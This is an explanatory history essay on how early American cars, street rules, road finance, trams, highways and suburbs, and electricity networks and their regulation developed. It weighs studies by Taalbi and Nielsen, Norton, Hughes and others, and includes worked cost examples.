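In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (2021), Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, economic historians at Lund University in Sweden, tested the usual explanations statistically. They assembled records of more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. They matched the models with data on the makers' locations, including local markets, roads, gasoline availability and electricity generation, then modelled how a maker's choice of engine depended on these conditions.

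The results count against the idea that electric cars were simply worse. According to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a news report on the study, electric cars cost more on average because makers aimed them at wealthy buyers. Once Taalbi and Nielsen allowed for performance and other features, the prices were about the same. The two kinds of car also had similar ranges, which grew at similar rates from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. Writing for general readers in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen put the average range of electric cars in the 1910s at about 90 miles per charge.

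Electricity supply did make a difference. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved roads mattered too, because cars with heavy batteries ran badly on rough country roads. Taalbi and Nielsen conclude that makers chose their engines to suit the conditions of the early 1900s, and that by the 1910s the industry was locked in. Power lines spread widely in the following decades, but makers did not go back to electric cars.

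To see how much the delay mattered, Taalbi and Nielsen used their model to calculate which engines carmakers would have chosen if the electricity grid had reached its 1917 or 1922 level by 1902, 15 or 20 years early. In both versions the balance tipped towards electric cars, especially in large cities. In a commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, Bakker (2021) reports that electric cars might have reached a market share of 68 to 79 per cent if the grid had come 20 years earlier. Even so, Taalbi and Nielsen consider a dual system like Kirsch's the most plausible outcome.

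The finding about location is stronger than the simulated market share. Electricity reached rich, densely built places first, and these places also had short journeys, good roads and customers who could afford a luxury car. Taalbi and Nielsen included roads and local markets in their analysis, but such closely related conditions are difficult to separate completely. Their records also list car models rather than sales, and their analysis describes makers' decisions, so it reflects buyers' wishes only as far as makers responded to them. A range of 90 miles per charge would not have satisfied someone on a week's tour who had to stop overnight in a village without electricity.

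The simulation also assumes a very large change. American electricity consumption grew roughly ninefold between 1902 and 1920, so the imagined grid would have been several times the size of the real one. Private companies had found most households unprofitable to serve, and it is unclear who would have paid to connect them. A country with that much electricity in 1902 would have differed in other ways. Makers of gasoline cars, for example, might have developed the electric starter sooner. The estimate shows only that a much better electricity supply could have changed the outcome, not that it would have.

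Lack of infrastructure nevertheless helps explain why electric cars did not at least remain in use in cities, which touring does not explain. City trams ran on electricity, but they drew it from their own wires, which private drivers could not use. Few homes had electricity, so most people who could have managed with a short-range city car could not charge one at home.

### Can the three-level account be wrong?

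Geels's account combines trams, streets, habits and engines, and critics worry that his framework could produce a similar account of almost any transition. Sorrell, who studies energy policy and innovation at the University of Sussex, objects that researchers have tried to make the framework extremely versatile when they should have been testing competing explanations. They also tend to rely on other people's research and to study historical cases one at a time, rarely comparing them.

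One of the seven criticisms Geels answers in *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* is that the landscape is a residual category, a place to put whatever the other two levels leave unexplained. For the American car, the landscape factors Geels and Schot list are urban growth, immigration, the hygiene movement, electricity, political reform, a larger middle class and new values such as fun and excitement. European cities were also growing, and they had hygiene campaigns and dung in the streets, but mass car ownership came there decades later. Lower incomes, which also belong to the landscape, may well explain the difference, but adding the decisive factor after seeing the result does not test the framework.

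It can also be unclear what counts as a regime. The electric tram replaced the old regime if that regime was horse-drawn transport, but if it was the street railway, the same companies only changed the power source on their existing routes. The innovation researcher Frans Berkhout and his colleagues made this objection about electricity, where a change of fuel may look like a revolution in power stations but a minor adjustment in the whole supply system. Geels and Schot answer that researchers must decide which system they are studying before applying the three levels. This makes a study consistent, but two researchers who choose different systems can still disagree about whether a transition took place.

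Geels and Schot defend the account more generally as a process theory. Such a theory explains an outcome by the order and timing of events and by how people responded to one another, rather than by isolating one variable and measuring its effect. They argue that this suits transitions, which last for decades and whose main cause can change over time. For example, price may matter most in one period and political power in another.

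They also tried to make the account more specific by distinguishing four pathways, according to how strong the outside pressure is, whether a new technology is ready, and whether it competes with the old system or can be added to it:

- **Transformation.** The pressure is moderate and no alternative is ready, so established firms adjust what they do.
- **Reconfiguration.** Firms adopt new components to solve particular problems, and these gradually change the whole system. Geels and Schot put the electrified factory and mass production here, which fits the slow progress from line shafts to unit drive.
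- **Technological substitution.** The pressure comes when a rival is ready, and the rival replaces the old technology, as steamships replaced sailing ships.
- **De-alignment and re-alignment.** Large and sudden changes break up the old system before any rival is ready. Several new technologies compete for a long time until one of them wins.

Geels and Schot use the American car to illustrate the last pathway but acknowledge that it does not fit. The electric tram became dominant within a few years, with no long contest, and then lost its position to the car. They therefore call the case a mixture of de-alignment and re-alignment followed by two substitutions. They accept this because the pathways are ideal types, simplified patterns that real events need not match exactly.

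They deserve credit for reporting the mismatch, which shows that a single pathway can fail to describe a case. But if researchers may combine the pathways in any order after the event, hardly any history could count against the set as a whole. Taalbi and Nielsen made a narrower claim that was easier to disprove. Their explanation would have failed if makers in well-electrified counties had been no more likely than others to build electric cars.

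## How streets and cities were rebuilt for the car

By 1905 gasoline cars had beaten electric and steam ones, but drivers still had to share the street with everyone else. Over the next fifty years American officials rewrote traffic rules, found new money for roads and let cities spread out along them. A council can repeal a traffic rule in an evening, but a tax is harder to repeal once road builders and drivers depend on it, and a suburb may last a century.

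### Sharing the street

In 1910, before American streets became places for motor traffic, most city people thought of them as public spaces open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others (Norton, 2007, *Street Rivals*). Children played on the roadway, vendors sold from pushcarts, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. In 1914 the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, had to ask residents not to manicure their nails on the tram tracks (Norton, *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*).

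The courts mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a rule in Joliet that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. In 1926 the law in Chicago still let pedestrians use any part of any roadway at any time.

When cars began to kill people in large numbers, the public blamed the drivers. Juries usually made the car owner pay. Floats in safety parades showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. More than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

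Most of the early remedies aimed to slow cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles per hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, and some residents wanted the law to require governors, devices that limit a car's speed. In Cincinnati 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local motoring interests paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the plan by about seven to one.

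The industry had won easily, but the petition frightened it. A car not much faster than a tram or a trotting horse had little to offer a city buyer. Norton argues that "motordom", as car makers, dealers and motoring clubs called themselves, learned from Cincinnati that it would have to change people's idea of what a street was for.

### The campaign against the "jaywalker"

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motorists used the word to answer "joy rider", the usual insult for a reckless driver. The word was still offensive in 1915, when New York's police commissioner applied it to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block. The New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

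Ridicule worked better than arrests at keeping pedestrians off the roadway. Police in Kansas City tried to enforce the rule but gave up after some women hit them with parasols. Safety campaigners tried embarrassment instead, and in San Francisco they pulled pedestrians into mock courts on the street. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting street corners had been acceptable when horses pulled the traffic. One couple collected about fifteen cards by repeatedly crossing outside the crosswalks. At a parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

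Los Angeles combined this kind of publicity with law. In 1924 a local traffic commission, whose president was Studebaker's leading salesman in the region, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to write a traffic code. From January 1925 pedestrians downtown had to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they had to raise a hand to stop the cars. The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcement, and every local radio station explained the rules each night for a week. At first police whistled at offenders instead of fining them, and the offenders had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. A year later police were arresting jaywalkers, and a visiting reporter found that pedestrians obeyed the signals just as drivers did.

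The industry also set out to change how newspapers covered accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major manufacturers except Ford, supplied reporters with blank accident forms. It collected the completed forms, decided who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before the first form had come back, George Graham, the manufacturer who proposed the scheme, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

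Norton searched five large newspapers and found "jaywalker" or a related word in 124 articles from 1924 alone, compared with 119 from all the years up to 1922. In November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, complained that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected the car industry was behind this. The timing is consistent with the news service having helped spread the word, but safety campaigns were also spreading it in those years, so we can't tell from the count how much the news service contributed.

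### A model law

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, chaired the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which began work in 1924. According to ITS International, which interviewed Norton, the conference based its Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles code.

The conference had a practical reason for wanting a single code. Stark, in *The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, describes a friend who drove from Washington to New York and made left turns in the wrong way in city after city, because each had its own rule. Stark was secretary of the committee that drafted the ordinance. It covered turns, signals, parking and the passing of trams, and it divided the street between drivers and pedestrians:

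- At a crossing with no signal or police officer, drivers had to give way to pedestrians.
- Away from crossings, pedestrians had to give way to drivers.
- At a signal, pedestrians who had started to cross on green could finish, even if the light changed.
- Cities could choose whether pedestrians had to obey signals as strictly as drivers.

Pedestrians had generous rights at crossings. Stark writes that they should not have to "jump, sidestep or sprint" to avoid a car there. But they lost their claim to the rest of the street. On a 400-foot block with a 10-foot crosswalk at each end, they would have kept priority over 5 per cent of the length. In practice, they often did not have even that. The Los Angeles Times remarked in 1925 that nobody used the right to stop cars by raising a hand, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

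In September 1928 the directors of the industry's National Automobile Chamber of Commerce endorsed the model ordinance and urged every municipality to adopt it (*25 High Points of the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, 1928). According to *Unified Rules*, a 1929 newspaper report, more than 3,000 municipalities had received copies, and motoring clubs were campaigning for it across the country.

### Did the rules follow demand?

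Other historians think officials adapted the streets because Americans wanted cars. *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (Bottles, 1987) makes this case for Los Angeles, where passengers complained for decades that the tram companies ran too few trams, refused to build cross-town lines and bribed officials. In 1920 the city council banned parking downtown to relieve congestion, but protests and pressure from business soon forced it to repeal the ban. Bottles takes the repeal as evidence that most residents wanted the council to help motorists.

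According to a summary of Bottles's book that Donnelly quotes in *Los Angeles and the automobile*, nine times as many people entered downtown by tram as by car in 1920, but by 1924 the numbers were nearly equal. The new pedestrian code took effect in 1925, so it cannot have caused that change, and the dates support Bottles on this point. The size of the majority in the Cincinnati vote is also hard to explain by advertising alone.

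Norton denies that streets dominated by cars resulted from either a democratic majority's choice or a free market. Motorists were still a minority in the cities, and people could want a car without wanting children kept off the roadway. Each additional car made the street more dangerous for everyone else, which gave other people a reason to stay out of it or to buy a car themselves. Someone who bought a car in 1926 did so when the streets were already full of cars, and might have preferred the streets of 1910.

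Demand explains why so many cars arrived, but cities could still have kept them slow. Norton's evidence helps explain why pedestrians had to make most of the concessions. However, the law may have mattered less than the speed and number of the cars. Britain never made it a general offence to cross mid-block, yet motor traffic took over its main roads too.

### Who paid for the roads

Early motorists had few good roads outside the cities. In 1904 only about 7 per cent of the country's 2.1 million miles of rural road had any surfacing, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Gas Tax At 100* (2019) explains that roads had been a local matter for more than a century.

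Congress began to share the cost of roads in 1916. *The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916* (U.S. Senate, 1916) offered the states money for "rural post roads", meaning roads that carried the mail. It provided $75 million for these roads and $10 million for roads in forests (U.S. Department of Agriculture, 1917). States had to match the money for post roads and set up highway departments to spend it. The act excluded most streets in towns of 2,500 people or more, so it did not directly help city traffic.

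In 1919 Oregon became the first state to tax gasoline to pay for roads, which gave it a more lasting source of money. Every other state had done the same within ten years, according to the Brookings Institution (2003). Motorists accepted the tax because it paid for something they wanted. Revenue also grew by itself, since more driving raised more money for roads, and the roads encouraged people to drive.

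The gasoline tax changed how officials thought about congestion. In the early 1920s, traffic engineers treated street space as scarce and often blamed motorists for crowding it. By 1930, Norton writes, they treated roads as goods that drivers had bought and that the authorities should supply on demand. Under this view, tram passengers and children playing in the street had no comparable claim because they paid no gasoline tax.

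Congress applied the principle nationally in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, which authorised about $25 billion over thirteen years for a 41,000-mile network, including routes through large cities. The federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost from a trust fund financed mainly by fuel taxes. A state therefore had to find only $10 million for a $100 million highway. A rail line at that price could have cost the city and state the whole sum, because regular federal grants for public transport began only in 1964. A mayor might reasonably have chosen the highway even if the railway would have carried more people.

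Americans still support spending fuel taxes on roads. Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Off Ramps to Fuel Taxes as Pump Prices Soar* cites a 2025 survey in which 75 per cent of respondents supported a 10-cent increase if the money went to road maintenance.

### Trams on a five-cent fare

Tram companies, by contrast, laid and maintained their own track, paved part of the street and paid local taxes. In many cities their contracts also fixed the fare at five cents. This fare had been profitable in the 1890s, but consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920.

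The Federal Electric Railways Commission (1920), which President Wilson appointed to investigate, reported that 62 electric railway companies with 5,912 miles of track were in receivership by May 1919, with their finances under the control of someone appointed by a court. Another 56 followed in the next thirteen months. The industry's net income had fallen from $56 million in 1917 to $20 million in 1918. Guy Tripp, who spoke for the companies, told the commission that they had been "living in a fool's paradise" and that the war had made them realize it.

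Taxes took about half a cent of each five-cent fare. This burden had grown little, from 9.2 per cent of operating expenses in 1902 to 10.1 per cent in 1917, while wages and the cost of materials had risen much faster. The Federal Electric Railways Commission also blamed the companies. Promoters had issued shares backed only by their hopes for the business, built lines into empty districts to sell land, and paid dividends while the track wore out.

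Regulators eventually gave way, and by July 1920 they had allowed fare increases in more than 500 cities, including a ten-cent fare in 69 of them. The fixed fare explains why many tram companies entered the 1920s with worn-out equipment and no credit, just as millions of people were buying cars. But because regulators had by then allowed these increases, it cannot explain what happened to trams in the following decades.

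City governments also protected the trams. In 1914 drivers in Los Angeles began using their own cars to carry passengers along tram routes, usually for a nickel. The cars were called jitneys, after the slang for a nickel. They were faster than trams and came more often, and by 1915 there were about 62,000 of them across the country. Slater (1997), in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*, describes how the tram companies persuaded cities to regulate jitneys. Some cities required insurance bonds that cost drivers a quarter to a half of their net earnings, and others kept jitneys out of the busiest districts. By the end of 1916 only about 6,000 were left.

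### Did General Motors kill the tram?

In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a Senate committee, claimed that General Motors and its allies had destroyed electric tram systems across the United States to sell buses and cars. The claim became popular, partly because it drew on a real criminal conviction.

According to the appeal judgment in *United States v. National City Lines* (Lindley, 1951), National City Lines bought local transport companies and replaced their trams with buses. From the late 1930s, General Motors, Firestone, Mack, Phillips and Standard Oil of California paid more than $9 million for shares in National and a related company, at above-market prices. In return, the two companies agreed to buy their buses, tyres and fuel from the investors. By 1947 the group owned or controlled 46 transport systems in 45 cities.

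A jury convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of supplies to those systems. It acquitted them of conspiring to gain control of the transport companies and to shut out rival suppliers. They were not charged with plotting to abolish trams. But the contracts forbade buying new vehicles that ran on anything except gasoline, which made it harder for those cities to return to electric power.

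Most of the decline of trams came too early for General Motors to have caused it. Slater reports that tram journeys fell from a peak of 13.8 billion in 1920 to 11.8 billion in 1929. By 1937, the year before National thought of asking its suppliers for money, half of the American cities with public transport had only buses. British operators, who had no connection with General Motors, had abandoned 57 tram systems by 1939. Bottles adds that the Los Angeles Railway had decided to replace nearly all its trams four years before a branch of National bought it in 1944. A public authority closed the railway's last tram lines in 1963.

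Slater, a businessman and adviser to the free-market Reason Foundation, argues that buses replaced trams because they were cheaper. In 1949 San Francisco spent $4.50 an hour to run a bus and $7.11 to run a tram. Buses also saved the cost of wires and rails, and they let passengers off at the kerb instead of in the middle of traffic. Small towns with few passengers switched first, as one would expect if track costs were the main problem.

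The cost of running a bus depended partly on public policy. Tram companies often decided to switch to buses when the city ordered them to repave a street. Bus companies didn't have to repave the streets they used, though they did pay fuel taxes and licence fees. If cities had paid for all the paving, trams might have lasted longer on busy routes.

Slater also attributes the first fall in tram travel more to the bus than to the private car, because total journeys by bus and tram kept rising until 1926. But city populations were also growing, and the total might have risen faster without cars. General Motors probably sped up the switch from trams to buses in some cities, but the conspiracy cannot explain the tram's national decline, let alone why so many Americans later stopped taking the bus.

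### Roads, suburbs and more driving

In Los Angeles, traffic began to push businesses out of downtown. Vehicle registrations there quadrupled between 1914 and 1922, according to the Metro Library's *The rise of cars in Los Angeles*. Downtown streets were narrow and often did not connect, and shoppers who could not get through went elsewhere. Stores opened branches in the suburbs, and residents and planners began to see a spread-out city as a better place to live. People in the new districts then needed cars to reach shops and jobs that had moved away from the tram lines.

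A rough calculation shows why trams could not easily follow. Suppose that people will walk up to half a mile to a stop. The area within reach is:

π × 0.5² = 0.79 square miles, or about 500 acres

The stop would serve 5,000 homes if the whole area had ten homes per acre, and 1,000 if it had two. The track would cost about the same either way, but at the lower density the company would have a fifth of the customers and would probably have to run fewer trams. Some of the remaining passengers would then buy cars.

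Measuring how much highways caused suburbs to grow is difficult because planners also built highways where suburbs were already growing. The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow addressed this problem in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007) by using a 1947 national highway plan. Planners had drawn its routes mainly to link distant cities and serve national defence, so a city in the path of several routes got more highways for reasons that had little to do with local commuting. Baum-Snow used the number of planned routes to predict how many highways each city would get, then compared changes in population between 1950 and 1990.

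Each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 per cent. Over those forty years the total population of central cities fell by 17 per cent, and Baum-Snow estimates that it would have grown by about 8 per cent without the interstate network. That would have made the cities about 30 per cent larger in 1990 than they actually were:

1.08 ÷ 0.83 = 1.30

Metropolitan areas, including their suburbs, grew by 72 per cent in the same period, so the suburbs would have taken most of the growth even without the interstates. Rising incomes, cheap mortgages and white families' flight from racially mixed neighbourhoods also contributed to the move outwards. The estimate depends on the planners of 1947 not having favoured cities that were about to spread out for other reasons.

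Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner examined the next step, from more road to more driving, in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They compared American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in driving that follows a 1 per cent change in road space. In simplified form the equation is:

log(distance driven) = constant + e × log(lane-kilometres of highway) + other local factors

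Cities may build more roads because they already have more traffic, which would make *e* misleading. So Duranton and Turner also predicted each area's highways from the 1947 plan, the railway routes of 1898 and the paths of nineteenth-century explorers. These old routes influenced where engineers built highways but should have little direct effect on how much people drive today.

Duranton and Turner estimated that if a city added 10 per cent more interstate lanes, driving on its interstates would rise by about 10.3 per cent, leaving each lane as full as before. The extra traffic came mostly from residents driving more, businesses running more trucks, and new people moving in, with little diverted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that better public transport reduced driving. If some drivers switch to a train, others apparently take up the space they leave.

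When a city widens a highway, more people can travel, so the road is not necessarily wasted even if it fills up. The result also comes from a period when most Americans already owned cars and lived in places suited to driving, so we cannot infer from it how drivers in 1920 would have responded to a new road.

### How a city becomes locked in

Lock-in can preserve a transport system that costs more to run than its alternative. In a hypothetical city, residents spend $100 million a year getting around by car. They would spend $80 million if the city had grown up around railways. Rebuilding it around railways would cost $1 billion, or $50 million a year at 5 per cent interest. Residents would save $20 million a year on travel but lose $30 million overall, so they keep driving.

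When a steam-driven factory wore out, its owner could design a new one around electric motors. The parts of a city wear out at different times, so people replace one house, shop or stretch of road at a time, and each replacement has to work with everything around it. Someone who builds a shop without parking in a district where everyone drives will lose customers, even if the whole district would be better off with fewer cars.

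Other people also came to depend on the car-based system. Fuel taxes gave highway departments a steady income and builders regular work. Families who had bought houses far from a station had good reason to vote for wider roads. Each group had something to lose from a change that others might not join, so they could all support the system without conspiring or even thinking it was the best one.

A technology can last without being locked in. Many Americans liked their cars and large gardens and would have chosen them even at the full price. To show lock-in, a critic has to show that people would prefer a different arrangement if they could have it without the expense and disruption of switching. That is hard to prove for a whole city, but when a government removes one piece of the system, we can see how much of the rest changes.

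### What New York has reversed

New York City has reversed two of these decisions. In 2024 its council legalised jaywalking, about a century after campaigners handed out 600,000 cards telling New Yorkers not to do it. The law took effect in early 2025. Pedestrians may now cross in the middle of a block or against a signal, though they must still give way to traffic outside a crosswalk. Supporters pointed out that police had given most jaywalking tickets to Black and Latino residents.

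The repeal was easy because it required no rebuilding and New Yorkers had largely ignored the old rule. But it left pedestrians with much less freedom to use the street than they had in 1910. Drivers still have priority between crossings, and parents would be no more willing than before to let a child play on Broadway.

Charging for road space was much harder. New York State passed a law in 2019 to charge drivers who enter Manhattan below 60th Street. In June 2024, weeks before a $15 charge was due to start, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it, citing the cost to working people. The charge began on 5 January 2025 at $9 for most cars during the day. The following month the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval, and the state went to court to keep the charge. In May 2025 a judge temporarily barred the federal government from punishing New York for continuing to collect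 it.

Drivers responded quickly. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported in January 2026 that about 27 million fewer vehicles had entered the zone in the first year, 11 per cent fewer than it would have expected without the scheme. The figure depends on that estimate, and the authority has an interest in a good result because it receives the revenue.

An independent comparison supports this. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), Cody Cook and colleagues used Google Maps traffic data to compare the zone with the centres of other American cities. In their first estimates, speeds rose by about 15 per cent in the zone, and also rose on roads outside it that drivers used to get there. These estimates cover only the first months, before people had time to change their jobs or homes.

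Duranton and Turner's work suggests why a congestion charge can reduce congestion when new roads and railways do not. When some drivers leave a free road, the faster traffic attracts others. With a charge, the drivers who would replace them also have to pay. New York has promised the revenue from its charge to public transport, where it is meant to support $15 billion of investment. Passengers and construction firms now have a reason to defend the charge, much as motorists and road builders once defended the gasoline tax.

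Manhattan was an unusually easy place to try charging drivers a $9 toll. Most people who worked there already came by subway, train or bus, so many drivers had another way to travel. In a suburb with two homes per acre and no railway, most people would have to pay the toll and keep driving.

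## How electricity networks grew and came under public rules

Since the 1880s, electricity companies have had to build enough capacity for the busiest moment of the year, leaving much of it idle at other times. New York has a similar problem with road space, and charges drivers most during the day, when it is scarce. Electricity companies tried to sell more power in the idle hours, which helped turn small city lighting companies into regional monopolies, and governments had to decide how to control them.

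### The cost of the evening peak

Electricity was too expensive to store, so a company had to generate it as customers used it. On a December afternoon in Chicago, factories and trams were still running when people switched on their lights. The company needed enough generators for that hour and paid interest on them all year.

Engineers measure how evenly customers use this capacity by the load factor:

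load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Suppose that a small station supplies only lighting. Its customers draw 1,000 kilowatts for five hours every evening, or 5,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The average load over 24 hours is 208 kilowatts, so the load factor is 21 per cent. If interest and other fixed costs come to $100 a day and fuel costs one cent per kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt-hour costs:

($100 ÷ 5,000) + 1 cent = 3 cents

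The company then finds two new kinds of customer. Workshops draw 600 kilowatts for nine hours and close before dark. Trams draw 200 kilowatts for eighteen hours, including the evening, which raises the peak to 1,200 kilowatts and the fixed costs to $120 a day. The company now sells 14,000 kilowatt-hours a day at a load factor of 49 per cent, and the cost falls to:

($120 ÷ 14,000) + 1 cent = 1.9 cents

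The timing of electricity use matters as much as the quantity. If the workshops stay open for an hour after dark in winter, the peak reaches 1,800 kilowatts. The company has to pay for that capacity all year, which raises the cost to 2.3 cents and removes more than a third of the saving.

A network that covers a large territory can meet demand with fewer generators because people in different places use the most power at different times. Two towns that each peak at 1,000 kilowatts need 2,000 kilowatts of generators if they have separate stations. If each uses only 600 kilowatts while the other is at its peak, connecting them means they need only 1,600. Engineers called this advantage diversity. A connected network can also run its most efficient stations all day and start the old ones only for the peaks, or use more hydropower and less coal when the rivers are high.

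### Insull and the system builders

Samuel Insull came to the United States from England in 1881, aged 21, to be Thomas Edison's secretary, and in 1892 he took over a small Chicago lighting company. Over the next three decades he merged it with about twenty other electricity companies to form Commonwealth Edison, which had a monopoly in the city. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the standard history of early electrification, Thomas Hughes calls people like Insull "system builders". They treated engineering, finance and politics as parts of one problem, and if a technical solution failed they tried a political one.

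*The System Must Be First*, a chapter of a later book by Hughes, describes how Insull sold power during idle hours. He offered low rates to customers who used power off-peak, such as chemical plants that ran day and night. In 1909 he opened an "Electric Shop", with household appliances on the ground floor and motor-driven machinery below. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, he also sought out amusement parks, and farming districts whose demand peaked in summer.

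Hughes sees a democratic spirit in Insull's low prices, because London companies of the time sold expensive light to hotels and wealthy households. Insull also had a commercial reason to charge less. In the example above, a night customer pays 1.5 cents per unit, which is less than the average cost, but the company still gains half a cent because the generators are already there and the fuel costs only one cent.

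### Reverse salients and momentum

Hughes borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. In a technical system, it is the part that holds back everything else. Spinuzzi (2004), in notes on Hughes's book, gives the example of the high cost of transmitting direct current, which held back Edison's system until alternating current offered a way around it.

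A reverse salient can also be a law or a lack of money. Around 1900 Insull began to replace steam engines with turbines, which were powerful enough for one station to supply far more than its old district. His city permit then became the obstacle, so he used his political influence to have it expanded. By the 1920s the hardest problem was raising enough capital to connect whole regions. The concept is more useful for organising a history than for predicting what will happen, since engineers often disagree about which part is the obstacle until someone has removed it.

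As a system grows, it gains what Hughes calls momentum, or resistance to changing direction. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the book, lists some of the reasons. Engineers have learned specialised skills, manufacturers have built factories to make the equipment, and banks have lent money against it. Momentum is a broader idea than lock-in, since it also includes the people who push for more of the same because their work depends on it.

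Hughes did not think that technology determines its own course. He thought early choices could have gone differently but became harder to reverse as investment accumulated. Systems can also lose momentum. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend his account to mature systems that people rebuild, fight over or abandon.

### Chicago, Berlin and London

Hughes compared three cities that had access to much the same machinery. His chapter titles give his conclusions: "The Dominance of Technology" for Chicago, "The Coordination of Technology and Politics" for Berlin and "The Primacy of Politics" for London.

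Chicago and Berlin each came to rely on a few large power stations. In Berlin, the electrical manufacturer AEG managed the supply company under an agreement that the city approved in 1888. Tulane Law School's *What's Old Is New Again* describes the result as a bargain between investors, industry and elected leaders. The supply company concentrated on factories and transport and took little interest in poorer households. The city took over the company in 1915, according to Stromnetz Berlin, the present network operator.

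London had 65 authorities running 70 power stations around 1910, according to the London Museum's *When did London get electricity?*. In 1904 and 1905 the engineer Charles Merz tried to get Parliament's permission for a single system. Hughes explains in *Managing Change* that the local authorities defeated him. They could not easily regulate a company whose wires crossed their boundaries, or take it into public ownership later, and some had invested in gasworks or small power stations of their own. Lloyd George told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

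Merz succeeded only after the First World War had made industrial strength a national concern. In the mid-1920s a government committee published a table showing that the British used less electricity per person than the people of Shanghai. Parliament approved the national grid in 1926.

Hughes argues that fragmented supply held back London's industry while Chicago's grew quickly. The delay clearly made London's electricity more expensive to produce, but Chicago was a younger city growing for many other reasons, and three cities are too few to separate the causes. Spinuzzi also objects to ranking technology against politics, and Insull's career supports the objection. Chicago had as much politics as London, though the large company usually won there, and Insull needed political favours to build the system that Hughes calls technologically dominated.

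### From insurers' rules to state commissions

Bad wiring started fires, and American fire insurers wrote some of the first rules to prevent them. New York's insurers issued a set in 1881, a year before the Pearl Street station opened. By the mid-1890s several codes conflicted, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a National Electrical Code. An owner who ignored the code might be unable to insure a building, and many cities later made it law. Electricity companies had little reason to object, because fires frightened their customers.

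Prices and territories caused more conflict. Many cities had licensed several electricity companies, hoping that competition would keep prices down. In 1898 Insull told his industry's national association that this was a mistake. Two companies on the same street would each put up wires but split the customers, so both would have higher costs per customer. He proposed that each area have one company and that a state commission set its prices. Investors would then face less risk and accept lower interest rates, which would make electricity cheaper.

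In 1907, New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions that could inspect a utility's books and cap its rates, and most states had one by the mid-1920s. Reformers supported them as protection for the public. A household with one possible supplier could not shop around, and a small town had no accountants to check a utility's claims about its costs.

Critics saw the state commissions as a way for companies to escape stricter local control. A city council could threaten to cancel a company's permit or build its own power station, and voters could punish councillors for high bills. David and Wright write that political changes in these years allowed utilities "largely to escape" regulation by towns and cities. Under state regulation, Insull could expand throughout Illinois without bargaining separately with every council.

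Falling rates helped factories to electrify, but larger stations were cutting the cost of generation at the same time, so the fall does not settle the argument. In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and reported that the commissions had little effect on rates, though other economists have since disputed their calculations. The two views are compatible, because a company could escape its city council and still pass on to customers part of what it saved by serving a larger territory.

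### The holding companies

State commissions had no authority outside their own states, and by the 1920s much of the industry belonged to holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. A holding company could help small-town utilities by raising money for them, lending them engineers and connecting their lines. Insull founded one, Middle West Utilities, in 1912, and by the mid-1920s it had several hundred subsidiaries in 32 states. Insull's companies together supplied about an eighth of the country's gas and electricity.

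Holding companies also let a promoter control a great deal of property with very little money. Suppose that a power company has plant worth $100 million, paid for with $50 million of bonds and $50 million of voting shares. Holding company A buys half the shares, which is roughly enough for control, for $25 million. It raises half of that sum from bonds and half from its own shares. Holding company B then buys half of A's shares for $6.25 million and raises the money in the same way. A promoter who buys half of B's shares has spent:

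$100 million × (½)⁶ = about $1.6 million

The structure was fragile because each company had to pay its bondholders before its shareholders. Suppose that in a good year the power company pays its shareholders $4 million, and that A and B pay 6 per cent on their bonds. A receives $2 million, pays $750,000 in interest and has $1.25 million left. B receives half of that, $625,000, and owes its bondholders $187,500. If the power company's dividend falls by half, A has only $250,000 left after interest. B receives $125,000 and cannot pay its bondholders, even though the power company is still profitable.

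Insull added another layer to his own companies after 1928, when he feared that the Cleveland financier Cyrus Eaton was buying enough shares to take control. The Depression then cut profits and share prices, and Middle West collapsed in 1932. His companies had about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. Franklin Roosevelt attacked him by name in the 1932 presidential campaign. Prosecutors charged Insull with fraud, but juries acquitted him. The companies that generated the power survived the Depression.

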